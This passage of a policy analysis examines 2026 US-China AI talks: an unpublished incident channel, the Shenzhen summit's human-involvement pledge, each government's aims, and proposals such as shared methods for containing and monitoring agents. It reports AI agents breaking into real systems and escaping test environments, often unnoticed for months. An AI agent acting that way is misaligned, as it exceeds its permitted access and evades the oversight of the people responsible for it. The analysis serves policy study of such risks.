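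By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or what the recipient of a warning should do, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche cited Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as a precedent. He also cautioned that the United States and China have no shared criteria for sending a warning and no shared understanding of how to respond.

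The Cold War comparison is also limited because Washington and Moscow each controlled their own missiles and could say what their forces were doing. AI agents belong to companies, and anyone in any country can run an open-weight model. If somebody in a third country lost control of agents running on Kimi K3, the Chinese government might know no more about it than the US government did.

The channel would make an accident less likely to turn into a conflict, and a quick warning could help the victim limit the damage. It would not make accidents less common, and it would do little about misuse unless the governments used it to warn each other about criminals or flaws in software both countries use.

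### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they held hands and hugged briefly, but that the disputes over AI chips remained unresolved.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. His wording changed during the interview, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first version covers a drone's choice of target, but the second probably doesn't. Under the second, a commander could approve an operation and leave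 thousands of later decisions to software.

"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word in the Lima statement. A person who has a few seconds to approve an AI system's recommendation is involved but may have little control over the decision.

China does not appear to have confirmed this agreement in public, so it deserves less weight than the Lima statement. If China accepts it, an AI system would be less likely to start or widen a war by mistake. But neither country could check that the other was complying, because a weapon that waits for human approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't.

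BigGo Finance also reported that the presidents had agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The report gives no details, and neither government seems to have published any, so the guardrails shouldn't count as an agreement yet.

Both governments had promised that the dialogue would meet again in November, but it isn't clear that it did. Two days before the summit, they still had not announced a date. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and officials could count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. But there seems to be no public record of a separate session, or of the two sides exchanging testing methods, as Bessent had expected. The only confirmed session of the dialogue is the one in New York. Within days of it, the presidents agreed on a channel, whose rules nobody has published. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December,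 at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Who needs the talks more?

Each side has said the other was open to talks out of weakness. Bessent said China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead. Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. They pointed to the AI partnerships with 28 countries that China announced in Shanghai in July.

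Both claims are partly bargaining tactics, since the side that needs an agreement more usually has to concede more. They are also aimed at domestic audiences. Bessent's version makes export controls look like a way to get China to negotiate, and the Chinese version makes catching up look like the way to earn American respect.

The launch of Claude Mythos Preview gives Bessent's version some support. It came five weeks before the Beijing summit, at a time when no Chinese company had a comparable model. On 13 May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, cited Mythos as an example of how quickly AI was advancing and why managing its risks had become a global issue. Mythos may have made the subject more urgent in Beijing, but Chinese interest in talking came before the launch. Zhao and Fu had called for cooperation in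 January and February.

Kimi K3 is weaker evidence for the Chinese version than it first seems. Washington had agreed to the dialogue two months before Reuters reported plans for it on 21 July, and by Bessent's own timetable the talks were already late. The report came five days after Moonshot announced the model, so the talks can look like a reaction to it, but at most Kimi K3 gave US officials a reason to stop delaying them.

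The gap hardly changed in these months. On Epoch AI's index, the leading Chinese model was about five months behind in April and about four and a half in July. A change that small can't explain why two governments that had barely discussed AI risk since 2024 began discussing it at one summit after another. Opinions about the gap changed much more, and officials respond to those too.

Later events also count against both accounts. After both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had come out, Xi told Trump that the two countries had even more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete. If China talks because it is behind, its interest should have faded as it caught up. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation two weeks before Xi's visit, and the Commerce Department tightened chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Washington should have been offering concessions instead if it talks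 because it is losing.

Accidents explain the September agreement better than the gap does. Over the summer, AI agents from several US companies broke into real systems, and in September the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly left Anthropic, accusing it and its rivals of gambling with people's lives. The two governments then agreed on a channel for incidents, which Chinese experts had proposed in May. The gap probably still mattered. China was close enough behind for its own accidents to worry Washington, and it could expect to match the US models involved in the break-ins within months.

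### What Washington wants

Bessent leads the US side of the dialogue. In June he said the biggest AI risk for the United States was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A negotiator with these priorities can accept incident alerts and an exchange of testing methods, because neither slows US companies down, but he is unlikely to accept a limit on the pace of development.

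Trump's position is similar. He dismissed warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence as a "sick conspiracy" meant to give China an advantage. He is reluctant to add guardrails, but he agreed to the incident channel. According to the Chinese account of their meeting, he also told Xi that dialogue was important because AI affects the future of humanity. These views are consistent if he thinks better communication can manage the danger without US companies having to give anything up.

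Washington also wants to protect US companies' technology, and Asia Times expected intellectual property to be near the top of the September agenda. This competitive aim is hard to separate from the safety aim, because less distillation would give defenders more time but also increase China's lag. Beijing therefore has good reason to suspect that a US request to limit distillation is really meant to hold China back.

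Washington's most obvious offer in return would be chips, but it has shown no sign of making it. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and only with a licence. He added that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to develop their own. If so, permission to buy more H200s wouldn't be worth much to Beijing. Washington would have to offer better chips, which would shorten the lag that Bessent wants to preserve.

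He also called the US technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A lead gives defenders time, but it doesn't stop anyone from using a Chinese model that is already online.

### What Beijing wants

Chinese officials want the United States to treat China as an equal. In his remarks at the White House (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026), Xi called both countries leading nations in AI, with "both the capability and responsibility" to manage it for good and keep it under human control. He also asked for fair treatment of Chinese companies in the United States. In his talks with Trump, he urged the two countries to use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, a polite objection to export controls.

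Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules on risk assessment that the United States had written alone. She wants each side to give the other the same kinds of information about incidents and tests. Cai doesn't speak for the government, but her concern fits what China has seen of US policy. The United States has cut off Chinese companies' access to chips while asking for Chinese restraint on distillation and on the spread of powerful models. Restraint in either area would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones.

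She also writes that the harder each country tries to make itself safe through a technological advantage, the less safe both may become. This applies to China's drive for self-sufficiency as much as to US export controls.

Cai also insists that a few technological powers must not run AI governance to the exclusion of other countries, and China's partnerships with developing countries give Beijing a reason to agree. This could limit what it accepts from Washington. An agreement that kept powerful open-weight models away from non-state actors might also keep them away from universities and companies in the poorer countries China is courting.

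Chinese officials have spoken encouragingly about safety. Before the May summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, talked about a "race to the top" and said the two countries should check the brakes before setting off. Neither government has yet shown that it would give anything up for safety. Beijing hasn't offered to delay a single open-weight release, and Washington hasn't offered anything that would affect its lead.

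### Proposals for the dialogue

Most proposals start with small steps. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even these. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University makes similar suggestions, including exchanges on how to test models, discussions of terminology, and exercises in which both governments work through a hypothetical AI incident.

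These exercises could be joint or parallel, and parallel ones would be easier to start. Each government would separately take the same scenario, such as a Chinese company's AI agent getting into a US port's computers, and work out whom it would call and what it would need to know. Comparing their answers would then show which rules the incident channel is missing, without either side revealing how its defences work.

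The exercises would probably also show that a threshold based on the type of model doesn't work. A rule based on what has happened would be clearer, because nobody would have to decide whether the model counted as superintelligent. Each government could promise to warn the other when an agent developed or run in its own country has entered a system in the other country without permission, or when the developer can't confirm that it has stopped the agent.

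An exchange of testing methods could do more against loss of control than the channel, because it could prevent accidents as well as limit their consequences. The governments could safely share methods for noticing that an agent has left its test environment, but not the questions in a held-out benchmark. Sharing a detailed test for biological weapons skills would also be unsafe, because the test could teach those skills. The best first subject is how to contain and monitor agents, because the answers would give little help to an attacker or a competitor.

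Some former US officials give a different reason for the talks, arguing that they can give Washington valuable insight into China's progress, risks and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may persuade Americans who care mostly about the US lead. It could also make the talks less useful, because if Beijing thinks the Americans have come to look for weaknesses, it will send diplomats with prepared statements instead of engineers who know what went wrong.

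### How the talks could backfire

US critics can object that China might use safety talks to catch up, since a method that makes agents more reliable also makes them more useful, and the US lead is only four to eight months. That risk justifies keeping some subjects off the agenda, but it is a weak reason to refuse talks altogether, because Chinese companies already learn far more from US models and published research than they could from a few meetings between officials.

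The talks could also give both governments an excuse to do nothing else. A president who doesn't want to regulate AI companies can point to a dialogue with China as evidence that he takes the danger seriously. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Junmin Wang of the University of Memphis called the May summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. The later meetings produced more, but nothing that AI companies have to obey.

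The incident channel creates a risk, because once it exists, the lack of a warning will look like evidence of an attack. In the power company example, an accident and an attack are equally likely at first. US officials believe that Beijing would send an early warning after 90% of accidents and 5% of attacks. They discover the agent themselves, having received no warning. On their assumptions, the probability of an accident falls from 50% to about 10%, and they may start to plan a response.

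Suppose instead that Chinese companies notice only a few of their agents' escapes in time, so that Beijing could send an early warning after 20% of accidents. Silence would then be weak evidence against an accident, and the probability of one would still be about 46%. The officials would badly underestimate that probability because they trusted the channel too much. The two governments could guard against this by telling each other honestly how long their companies usually take to notice an escape. In 2026, some of the best-known US companies usually took months to notice one.
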